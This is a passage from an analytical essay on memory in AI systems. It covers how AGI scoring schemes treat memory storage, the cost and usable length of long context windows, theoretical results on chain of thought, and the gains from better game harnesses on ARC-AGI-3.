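| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

GPT-5 falls 43 points short of a full score. Storage accounts for 10 of those points, a little under a quarter, and the three memory abilities together account for 22, just over half. Those 22 points combine several quite different weaknesses, so no single memory problem explains most of the shortfall.

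GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get full marks for working memory in text. These tests are easy for a language model. In one, the grader gives a list such as "Apple, 9, Truck, 3, Lamp, 6" and asks which number came after "Truck". In another, the model adds 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverses it. Tests this short show almost nothing about how well a model can use a context window that holds several books.

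The six missing points are all in other media. GPT-5 lost both points for sound, where the tests include recognising a voice from an earlier collection and repeating a sentence with a sigh in the middle. It lost three of the four points for images, where the tests include editing a picture step by step, keeping track of directions inside a filmed kitchen, and answering questions about a film up to three hours long. It also lost one of the two points for combining media. One test of this is the dual n-back, in which the system follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds and reports when an item matches the one two steps earlier.

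Some of these failures may have causes other than memory, since a system that can't process a film gets no mark for remembering it. A longer context window for text wouldn't win any of the six points, because the scheme scores long-document handling under reading. GPT-4 lost marks in reading partly because of its small window, and GPT-5 recovered them.

GPT-5 also lost points for retrieval. It lost two of the six points for fluency, which covers tasks such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute. It lost all four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident statements of things that aren't true. To earn those four, a model must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, without searching for the answers. This is a problem with knowledge already in the weights, so being able to store new memories wouldn't obviously fix it.

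So persistent writable memory would directly address 10 of the 43 missing points, rather than 22. It might also raise other scores indirectly, since Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the abilities depend on one another, but their table doesn't measure that effect. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with two of those points coming from working memory and none from storage. A complete lack of storage evidently didn't prevent large gains elsewhere, though it could limit progress more as the easier gains run out.

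### Newer models

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a June paper that assesses rival definitions of AGI, also relies on the 2025 figures. The 57% score is therefore for a model more than a year old.

At least one of its marks is probably out of date. GPT-5 got zero for adaptation, which is worth one point and is tested with a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this test to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that benchmark using the organisers' own harness, where leading models had previously scored about 1%, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a September 2026 consultancy blog post.

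Forrester adds that "the learning dies with the run". The post uses its own criteria for AGI and isn't a careful memory test, but the remark is unsurprising. If Astra's weights stay frozen in use, it would score zero for storage under the 2025 rules, as GPT-4 did, however quickly it learns a game while playing.

### One zero, several verdicts

The total also depends on how the ten scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, so a perfect score for memory storage would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 67. They recognise that amnesia could severely limit even a system that scored 90, so they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

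Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the sum is the wrong formula because it allows strength in one ability to make up for the absence of another. One alternative is the geometric mean. If $s_i$ is the mark for ability *i* as a percentage, then

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{10} s_i\right)^{1/10}$$

A single zero makes the product zero, so GPT-5 scores zero and would do so even with full marks for the other nine abilities.

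The geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0% to 1% and nothing else changed, *G* would jump from 0 to about 39. Raising storage from 1% to 100% would only take *G* to about 61. Under this formula, the first percentage point of storage is a larger advance than the other 99 combined, which is hard to believe.

Fourati therefore uses a whole family of averages:

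$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low marks even more. The coherence score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati worked from a total of 58 for GPT-5, not 57, which makes little difference.)

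Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from breaking down, which is why GPT-5 gets a geometric mean of 16 in his results rather than 0. A replacement ten thousand times smaller would have given about 6, so the 16 reflects the choice of replacement more than GPT-5's performance.

Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is a storage mark of 30%. This adds 3 points to the sum but raises the coherence score from 24% to about 55%. The coherence score therefore makes storage look like by far the most valuable thing to improve, mostly because of how the formula treats zeros and not because of any evidence that better storage would improve what the system can do.

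As an external check, he notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its 6% on another hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because there are only two models, the scales aren't comparable, and neither benchmark tests whether a system remembers anything from one session to the next. Astra's results are also hard to reconcile with the coherence score. If Astra stores nothing between sessions, its score can't rise above about 40% however good it becomes at everything else, yet it did well on the benchmark that followed ARC-AGI-2.

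A deaf adult might score zero for auditory processing, which would make the geometric mean of her scores zero, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Anyone who argues that a zero for storage rules out general intelligence has to explain why storage is more essential than hearing.

### Which abilities hold the others up?

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) tries to explain this by treating intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, a term from the philosophy of science for a set of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Members of a species, for instance, share many traits because of common ancestry and reproduction. Similarly, Reynolds thinks general intelligence consists of a set of abilities plus whatever keeps them working together under stress. An ability deserves more weight if others depend on it. He argues that a system that stores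 nothing can't build on its experience, whereas a slow one can still learn over time.

That is a good reason to care more about storage than about speed. Oddly, though, Reynolds's sample weights make storage count for less than before. He bases them on how strongly each ability correlates with *g* in people, and partly on his judgement about which abilities depend on which. Reasoning gets 14%, storage 7% and speed 6%. With these weights, GPT-5's total rises to about 64, and perfect storage would add only 7 points. Reynolds presents the weights as illustrative and admits that correlations with *g* don't measure which abilities depend on which.

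His other proposal is more useful. He wants testers to teach a system new items, confirm that it has learned them, and test it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days, without tools. If $s_{t,0}$ is the score on item *t* straight after teaching and $s_{t,\delta}$ is the score after delay δ, the retention index is

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{|\Delta|}\sum_{\delta \in \Delta}\min\left(1,\ \frac{s_{t,\delta}}{s_{t,0}}\right)$$

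where *T* is the set of items and Δ the set of delays. A system that keeps everything scores 1, and a frozen model without notes scores about 0. As a rough guide, Reynolds suggests that people might retain 85% after a day and 70% after a week on similar tasks. An index like this could register a system that remembers some of what it learned, which matters if companies start to deploy models whose weights change in use.

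Reynolds also worries that a single test can make a temporary performance look like a lasting ability. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning, then 30% on similar problems a day later in a new session. This is a strange worry to have about a frozen model, because frozen weights can't learn or forget. A drop like that would mean the first score relied on something left in the context, or the second day's problems were harder.

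### Are long contexts and retrieval a kind of cheating?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide the missing storage with "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. One example is filling a huge context window with material that a person would remember. The other is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and pastes what it finds into the context.

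Part of the criticism is that long contexts take a lot of compute, can overload the model's attention, and won't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Experiments can test these claims, and the results may change as models improve. The other part is that the workarounds create "a brittle illusion of general capability", which is harder to assess because it assumes some way to tell an illusion of memory from real memory.

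To check this, Reynolds proposes testing the system with all its outside supports, then with damaged ones (for example, with 30% of the database corrupted or the context window cut to a fifth), and then with none. If the score falls by less than 20 points at each step, that would mean the supports extend an ability the system has. If it falls by more than 30 points at the first step, or collapses at the second, that would mean they were replacing an ability it lacks. In his invented examples, one system's retrieval score goes from 80% to 70% to 65%, and another's from 80% to 45% to 20%. He doesn't apply the test to a real model.

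The test makes sense for skills but works less well for memory. If a model can do arithmetic only with a calculator, it is fair to say that it can't do arithmetic. An assistant that keeps Hartley's invoice format in a file will also fail once someone deletes the file. But Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that would change continually with experience, and removing the adapter would erase its memories too. An accountant with 200 clients would also do badly on invoice formats without her files. Any removable store of memories fails this test, so the result depends on which parts one counts as belonging to the system.

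The charge is more convincing as a complaint that notes are unreliable. The tests that require a system to follow a preference unprompted after a week are a good way to detect missing or overlooked notes. Graders could run them twice, once with a product's memory feature on and once with it off. The first score would show how well the product remembers, and the difference would show how much of that comes from the notes, neither of which a single score of zero shows.

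### What the human correlations can show

The argument that working memory limits intelligence comes largely from research on people. In 1990 the psychologists Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal suggested that reasoning ability might be little more than working-memory capacity, because the two were so strongly correlated in the people they tested. Later researchers have mostly agreed that the link is substantial but disagreed about whether the two are nearly the same thing. Fourati argues that a limit on a basic process can hold back higher-level thinking, relying on related work by Astrid Fry and Sandra Hale on working memory, processing speed and reasoning in children.

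A strong correlation across people between working-memory capacity, *W*, and reasoning ability, *R*, could have more than one explanation. Capacity might directly affect reasoning, so that $R = cW + e$, where *e* covers everything else. Or both might depend on a shared cause *G*, such as health or schooling, so that $W = aG + e_1$ and $R = bG + e_2$. Increasing a person's *W* alone would improve her reasoning only in the first case.

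Even if capacity does limit reasoning in people, it may not limit a machine. Suppose that reasoning depends on whichever is scarcer, capacity or some other resource *Q*, such as skill at choosing the next step:

$$R = \min(W, Q)$$

People can hold only a few items in mind at once, so *W* may well be the smaller number for most of them, and those with more capacity will reason better. A model that can attend to hundreds of thousands of tokens may have far more *W* than *Q*, in which case extra capacity would not help it. Replacing working memory with storage in the same formula shows why a score of zero for storage might matter a great deal for one task and not at all for another.

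GPT-4 and GPT-5, the two graded models, both got full marks for working memory in text, but the reasoning score rose from 0 for GPT-4 to 7 for GPT-5. This is not what one would expect if the human correlation between working memory and reasoning carried over directly to AI. It is weak evidence, though, because the text tests are too easy to distinguish the models and GPT-5 also handles long documents better.

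Hendrycks and colleagues note in their appendix that reasoning tests strongly predict how people do on other cognitive tests, but that this may not hold for AI systems. They weight every ability equally because they don't know which ones matter most in a machine. That caution conflicts with their statement that storage is "perhaps the most significant bottleneck". Their scores show where GPT-5 is weakest, but not which weakness most limits the rest of the system.

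Reynolds would like to settle such questions by damaging or improving one ability and measuring the effect on the others, but he notes that this is largely infeasible in people. It is much easier with a language model, because a researcher can give the same model more or less memory without changing its weights.

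## How much can a model work on at once?

Patel argued that six months on the job can't fit into the context window because the key-value cache can't keep growing. For a single worker, whether he is right depends partly on hardware limits, which we can check with simple arithmetic, and partly on how well models use a very long context, which has to be tested experimentally.

### The size of the key-value cache

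A transformer layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads. For every token, each layer stores one key and one value per key-value head, so the cache takes up

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times L \times H \times d \times b \times n$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of key-value heads, *d* the length of each key or value, *b* the bytes per number and *n* the number of tokens. The 2 is there because every key has a value.

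Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and vectors of 128 numbers, normally at 2 bytes each. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kB per token. A text file needs about four bytes for the same token, so the cache takes roughly 80,000 times as much room as the text. A million tokens would need 328 GB. By comparison, the model's weights need 140 GB at the same precision, and an H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory. (Llama 3's actual window was much shorter than a million tokens.)

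Long contexts also make each new token more expensive. The hardware reads the cache for each token it produces, and larger caches leave room for fewer users on the same chips. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on three open models. Increasing the window from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens multiplied the cost of each generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, by 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and by 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

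Engineers have found ways to reduce nearly every term in the formula. Llama 3 reduces *H* by having its 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, which makes the cache an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. The Chinese company DeepSeek has shrunk the cache much further. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) reports that V4-Pro's cache at a million tokens is a tenth the size of V3.2's and about 2% of what a conventional design with Llama 3's key-value heads would need.

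A later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* by DeepSeek (2026), describes a model that cuts the long-range part of its cache to 890 bytes per token. The model merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, shares entries between layers, and stores numbers in four bits instead of sixteen. A separate cache covers only the most recent tokens, so it stops growing after a certain point. The long-range cache for a million tokens takes 0.89 GB, about 1/368 of what Llama 3 would need. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter.

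These are the company's own figures, and they don't mean that the model uses all million tokens equally well. The model saves computation partly by attending to only a small selection of long-range cache entries at each step, so a token can be in the context window without directly affecting the next word.

### Six months of work, in tokens

There is no standard figure for how many words a worker reads, hears and produces in a day, so any estimate has to assume one. If the figure is *w* words and each word takes *r* tokens, a record of *D* working days comes to *n* = *Dwr* tokens. Belcak and colleagues use about 1.33 tokens per English word. Six months contains about 125 working days, allowing for a few holidays.

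An office worker who reads for three hours a day at 240 words a minute and spends two hours in conversation at 150 words a minute would read, hear or speak about 60,000 words a day. Over six months, or 125 working days, that is about 10 million tokens at 1.33 tokens per word. A record of only her emails, messages and main documents might come to 10,000 words a day. Epoch AI's suggestion of 40 million tokens for several months of work is much more generous. Spread over 125 days, it allows 240,000 words a day, equivalent to reading at 500 words a minute for eight hours without a break.

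| What the record includes | Words a day | Tokens in six months | Cache at Llama 3 70B's rate | Cache at V4.1-Flash's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, messages and main documents | 10,000 | 1.7 million | 545 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Nearly everything read, said and heard | 60,000 | 10 million | 3.3 TB | 8.9 GB |
| Epoch AI's figure | 240,000 | 40 million | 13 TB | 36 GB |

The middle estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. It could be too low because it leaves out images, wordless activity on a screen, and thinking, which a person can do silently but which takes up room in the window when a model reasons in writing. It could be too high because people reread the same documents, and a record needs only one copy of each.

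The context windows that Belcak and colleagues list for 2026 models range from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest would hold *War and Peace*, which is about 753,000 tokens. But at 80,000 tokens a day, a million tokens is only about two and a half weeks of work. Even the record of emails and documents would not fit.

So six months of work doesn't fit in these windows, but limited storage is no longer a good explanation for that. At V4.1-Flash's memory use per token, a cache for 10 million tokens would fit on one H100 with plenty of room left. For a single worker, that largely answers Patel's objection to a growing cache.

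Reading the record is a harder problem. Ordinary attention compares each token with itself and every token before it, which makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons for *n* tokens, so a record ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Selective attention reduces this work, but V4.1-Flash still accepts only a million tokens. *CorpusQA* (2026) asks questions about whole collections of documents, including some of 4 and 10 million tokens. These exceeded the limits of every model it tested, so it gave them to systems that search the documents or take notes on them.

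### Advertised and usable length

The advertised length of a context window is the number of tokens that a provider will accept. The usable length is the number at which the model still works well, and it depends on the task. If *A*(*m*) is the model's accuracy on a task with *m* tokens of context and τ is the lowest acceptable accuracy, then

$$n_{\text{usable}} = \max\{\,n : A(m) \ge \tau \ \text{ for all } m \le n\,\}$$

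A provider can advertise one length for a model, but the model's usable length varies with the task and τ.

Early tests measured little more than search. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, a tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. RULER, from 2024, added tasks with several needles, chains of variables to follow and common words to pick out. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated for the leading models, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to tell them apart.

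In a conversation quoted by the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dario Amodei gave one explanation for why models do worse with longer contexts. Performance may degrade if a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Dwarkesh Patel takes this as a hint that skill on short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones.

By late 2026, the search problem looked close to solved, at least by one company's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a harder needle test called MRCR. The model receives a long conversation in which a user has asked for many pieces of writing, including eight that fit the same description, and must reproduce a particular one of the eight. Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Willison (2026), *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer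 Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing problems with long contexts, though he hadn't yet tried the model. OpenAI lists no competitors' MRCR scores and no results from other long-context tests.

Performance has declined much more steeply on tests that require a model to combine many facts. *Oolong* (2025) includes documents made up of thousands of small classification problems, with questions about the totals, such as which label is most common. CorpusQA has similar questions about patterns across a collection.

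| Test | Model | Shorter context | Longer context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oolong, synthetic documents | Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% at 8,000 tokens | 62.4% at 128,000 |
| Oolong, synthetic documents | GPT-5 | 85.6% at 8,000 | 46.4% at 128,000 |
| CorpusQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2% at 128,000 | 50.7% at 1 million |

These models are all older than Astra, so we can't infer its performance from these figures. Still, the figures show that a good score on a needle test is poor evidence that a model can work out totals across a long text. GPT-5 lost almost half its accuracy on Oolong at a length well within its advertised context window.

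### Why combining facts is harder than finding one

A simple model of attention helps explain why search scales so well. Suppose the needle's key matches the query with score *s* and every other token scores 0. From the attention formula, the needle's weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}$$

To keep this at 90%, *s* must equal ln(9(*n* − 1)). That is 9.1 for a thousand tokens and 16.0 for a million, so the required score less than doubles when the context becomes a thousand times longer.

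Decoys that resemble the needle hurt retrieval far more than length does. If *k* decoys each score δ less than the needle, the needle's weight is only $1/(1 + k e^{-\delta})$, even with no other text. With eight decoys and δ = 1, that is 25%. Real models have many heads and layers, which can separate the candidates in stages. The eight similar requests in MRCR act as decoys for one another, which makes Astra's result more impressive.

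Computing a total is a different problem, because every record matters. If a model independently judges each record correctly with probability *p*, and an answer needs all *N* judgements to be right, it succeeds with probability $p^N$. At *p* = 99.9%, this is 90% for a hundred records but 37% for a thousand. In practice some mistakes cancel out, so the formula underestimates the chance of success when an approximate total is enough. But it explains why a model could be very reliable on each record and still get the total wrong for a long document.

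*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (July 2026) separated some of these effects. Jain and Velingker gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, or 128,000 tokens, and asked for a run of five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order. One variant asked for the longest alphabetical run. The list contained only one run of five and none longer, so the correct answer was the same, but the model now had to rule out a longer run elsewhere in the list. Another variant added eight decoys, each a run of five with one pair of strings in the wrong order.

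| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sorted run of five words | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest sorted run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find the run of five, decoys scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find the run of five, decoys clustered near it | 98% | 70% | 64% |

All three models used high reasoning effort. When Jain and Velingker put the same eight decoys near the target, the scores recovered completely. So the models could tell a sorted run from a nearly sorted one, and failed only when they had to do it in many places far apart. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster forms a distinctive region that the model can find first and then examine.

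Some of the collapse comes from the set-up. The models could write at most 16,000 tokens, including their reasoning, which is too few for even one token per word in the list. Most failures came from hitting that limit. When Jain and Velingker raised it to 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the plain search rose from 62% to 92%. Scores on the harder variants also rose but stayed below those on the plain search. When they then used shorter words, fitting 60,000 of them into the same 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. The number of things to check evidently matters as well as the number of tokens.

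It is hard to know how much this would matter to an assistant at work. A few lines of code would solve every variant almost instantly, and most agents can run code. Code is less useful when each judgement depends on meaning, such as deciding which of 3,000 client emails contain a complaint. The model then has to read each email, and how much this matters depends on what it does with the results.

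Keeping a running total seems to help models a great deal. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), models that read all the records at once got between 29% and 43% of 174 reasoning tasks right. Asking them to reason step by step moved those scores to 31% and 36%, hardly an improvement. On a larger set of 3,969 tasks, a Qwen model scored 89% when given a compact running summary of the records and 93% when given the exact totals. The two sets of tasks differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the large gap suggests that models have much more difficulty building the total than reasoning from it.

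### Working from a short context

Belcak and colleagues argue that a model may not need to hold much at once if a good summary is enough. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including repairs to real software. Whenever the context reached a limit, the model wrote a summary of its progress, and the harness started a new conversation containing only the task and the summary. They tried limits from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Accuracy ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full history.

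They also tried discarding the history after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2% this way and 70.0% with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 84.4% to 82.4%. The largest context in a typical run was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

This is good evidence that current models can carry on from a short written state, but weaker evidence about very long work, because most of these tasks weren't very long. On the two benchmarks where Belcak and colleagues report the figures, a typical run with full history peaked at 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the longest reached 200,000. Six months of work is hundreds of times longer than the typical run, so a detail that seems irrelevant when the model writes a summary has far more time to become important.

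One study put the text of long documents in files and let the model read parts of it with command-line tools. Compared with reading everything at once, this changed Opus 4.5's accuracy by −0.4 to +40 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by +1 to +31. Some of the larger gains may have come from the tools, since a command can search or count perfectly. Splitting a document can also help smaller models. *Trained Agentic Context Management* trained a small Qwen model to divide documents among agents that each saw at most 8,000 tokens. The model matched GPT-5.4 on Oolong's synthetic documents longer than 40,000 tokens.

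Summaries lose information, which can cause an agent to fail at a task. In an example from Belcak and colleagues, an agent tosses a coin many times and later has to report the result of one particular toss. No summary of fixed size can keep every result indefinitely, so they propose saving the whole history outside the context and letting the agent search it. OpenAI has added something similar to its coding tool Codex, where Astra can keep notes and search its earlier context windows. An assistant could search six months of records in the same way, as long as it recognised when something in them was relevant.

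### What written reasoning adds in theory

A model's working space holds its own writing as well as its input, and theorists have proved that this writing changes what a transformer can compute. A shell game shows why. Someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups in pairs. Suppose the ball starts in position 1 and the swaps are 1 with 3, 2 with 5, 3 with 4, and 1 with 4. The ball is then in position 3, still 3, then 4, and finally 1. Each step needs only the current position and the next swap:

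$$q_i = \delta(q_{i-1}, \sigma_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the position after swap $\sigma_i$, and δ is the rule for updating it. A device that works this way, with a fixed number of possible states, is a finite automaton.

A transformer that answers without written reasoning passes the whole list of swaps through its layers once. A longer list gives each layer more to do in parallel but adds no layers, so the model can't simply take the swaps one after another. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, using simple gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, essentially all known results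 on transformers without written reasoning place them in this class. Tracking a ball under five cups is outside TC⁰, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe are different turn out to be the same.

The limit is less severe in practice because it concerns lists that grow without end. A circuit can merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so a thousand swaps take only ten rounds. A model with dozens of layers could in principle use this method on any list that fits in its context window, although it may never learn the method in training.

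The problem is much easier if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap. That position becomes part of the context, so the next step only has to combine it with one more swap. Writing intermediate steps before the answer is called chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's power depends on how many steps it may write for an input of length *n*.

| Written steps | What some transformer can solve |
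|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Perhaps slightly more, but nothing beyond what a computer can solve with about log *n* of working memory |
| About *n* | Every finite-automaton problem, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Theorists treat the last class, called P, as a rough definition of the problems that computers can solve efficiently. The proof uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape that it reads and writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. To find out what is on the tape at a given place, it uses attention to look back for the last token that recorded a change there. If TIME(*t*) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps and CoT(*t*) the set that transformers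 can solve with about *t* written steps, then

$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The tilde means that the right-hand side omits logarithmic factors. The squares appear because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones, which a Turing machine has to go through one by one.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that letting transformers write more steps keeps expanding the set of problems they can solve. For any reasonable number of steps *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*, and any ε > 0, some problems need more than *r*(*n*) steps but no more than about $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$. For example, transformers can solve some problems with about $n^{1.01}$ steps that none can solve with about *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds already implied a weaker version of this result, with a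 gap between *t* and $t^9$ steps. Le and colleagues narrowed the gap by adding filler symbols to the input, so that the same amount of work is smaller relative to the input's length.

If a model must keep its input and every written step in context, their combined length, *n* + *t*(*n*), can't exceed the context window. In the cups problem, the model can discard all but the latest position. Other problems require keeping much more of the record, so the size of the window limits how far the model can reason.

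### A fixed model with an unlimited notebook

A model that reads at most a fixed number of tokens can receive only finitely many different inputs. If it always gives the same reply to the same input and stores nothing outside that input, it is an enormous finite automaton. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that adding an external memory removes this restriction without changing the weights.

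Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, to a memory that stored text under named labels. In each cycle, a simple program fetched an instruction from the memory, inserted the symbol at the current place on a simulated tape, and passed the result to the model. The model output the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next instruction, and the program saved these. The instructions described a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can. Because this machine has only 15 states and 2 symbols, Schuurmans could check all 29 cases that might arise, and the model's output was correct in every one.

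The result was fragile. Some other models failed, Schuurmans had to adjust the wording carefully, and he couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if X, then Y, otherwise Z". *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later noted that the finding was weaker because it relied on outside programs to manage the memory, and argued that ordinary text generation can be universal without such programs.

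Universality also doesn't require intelligence, since a table with 29 entries could have replaced the language model in this experiment. The proof rules out one argument against external memory, that a model with fixed weights and unlimited notes must be unable to carry out some computations. But it gives no reason to expect that the model will write useful notes or follow a long procedure efficiently.

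### Why "can compute" doesn't mean "will learn to compute"

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems show that some choice of weights would make a transformer solve a problem, but not that training would find those weights. Their constructions also use an idealised form of attention, a slightly modified architecture, and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. They point out that even with the right weights, a polynomial number of steps is probably too many to run on a large model.

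Training can easily produce a different method. If nearly all the shell games in the training data have fewer than 20 swaps, a model may learn patterns that work for short games but fail on a game with 500 swaps. Examples that give only the final position don't teach the model to write down the positions in between. Even a model that has learned the right method can make mistakes. At 99.9% accuracy per swap, it would complete a thousand swaps without an error only 37% of the time, and a single error usually leaves the ball under the wrong cup.

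PredicateLongBench shows how far models can fall short of what theory allows. To find the longest sorted run in a list, a reader needs to remember only the previous word, the start and length of the current run, and the start and length of the best run so far. A transformer that wrote an updated record after every word would need a number of steps roughly proportional to the length of the list, which is well within what the theorems allow. The leading companies hide their models' full reasoning, so Jain and Velingker examined open models instead. Some found the right place in the list but then expressed uncertainty and kept repeating the same line. Others copied long stretches of the list word for word, even when instructed not to.

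## What happened when the same model was given better memory?

In 2026, several groups tested the same model with more and less memory, mostly on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra did well. They changed only the harness, which changed what the model could carry from one move to the next. Any difference in score therefore comes from the harness, though a harness can affect more than memory.

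### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, built the benchmark to measure how efficiently a player learns something new. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, each with at least six levels. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In the game g50t, for example, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to use ghosts to hold switches open.

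The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a typical successful person takes. If the person needs $h_l$ actions on level *l* and the model needs $a_l$, the model's score for that level is

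$$S_l = \min\left(\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game with *n* levels is an average in which later levels count for more:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

A further cap prevents very fast play on some levels from making up for levels the model never finished. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person on every level scores 25%. One that matches people on the first three of six levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. So most of the score depends on the model using what it learned early in a game to finish the later levels. Before the launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed memory among the abilities the games would require.

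Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which are harder, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. Scores on the public games therefore aren't directly comparable with official scores.

### Sol with and without its earlier reasoning

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. This puzzled OpenAI, because Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the low score to the official harness.

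After every move, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and guesses behind them. Suppose Sol worked out on move 12 that a certain key rotates a piece to match a target, and replied only with the name of the key. On move 13, it would have to work out again what the key does.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 boards. One level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the record of a level's beginning could be deleted before Sol reached the end.

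Bigio and Sanders changed both settings. Their harness kept the private reasoning in the conversation and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. They estimate that the average person in the foundation's tests would score 48%. The improvement should be measured from 13.3% because the official 7.8% comes from the harder games.

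The drop in tokens makes sense if Sol had been working out each game again before every move. If understanding a game takes *u* tokens and choosing a move takes *d*, then *n* moves take about *n*(*u* + *d*) tokens when the earlier reasoning is discarded, but only *u* + *nd* when it is kept.

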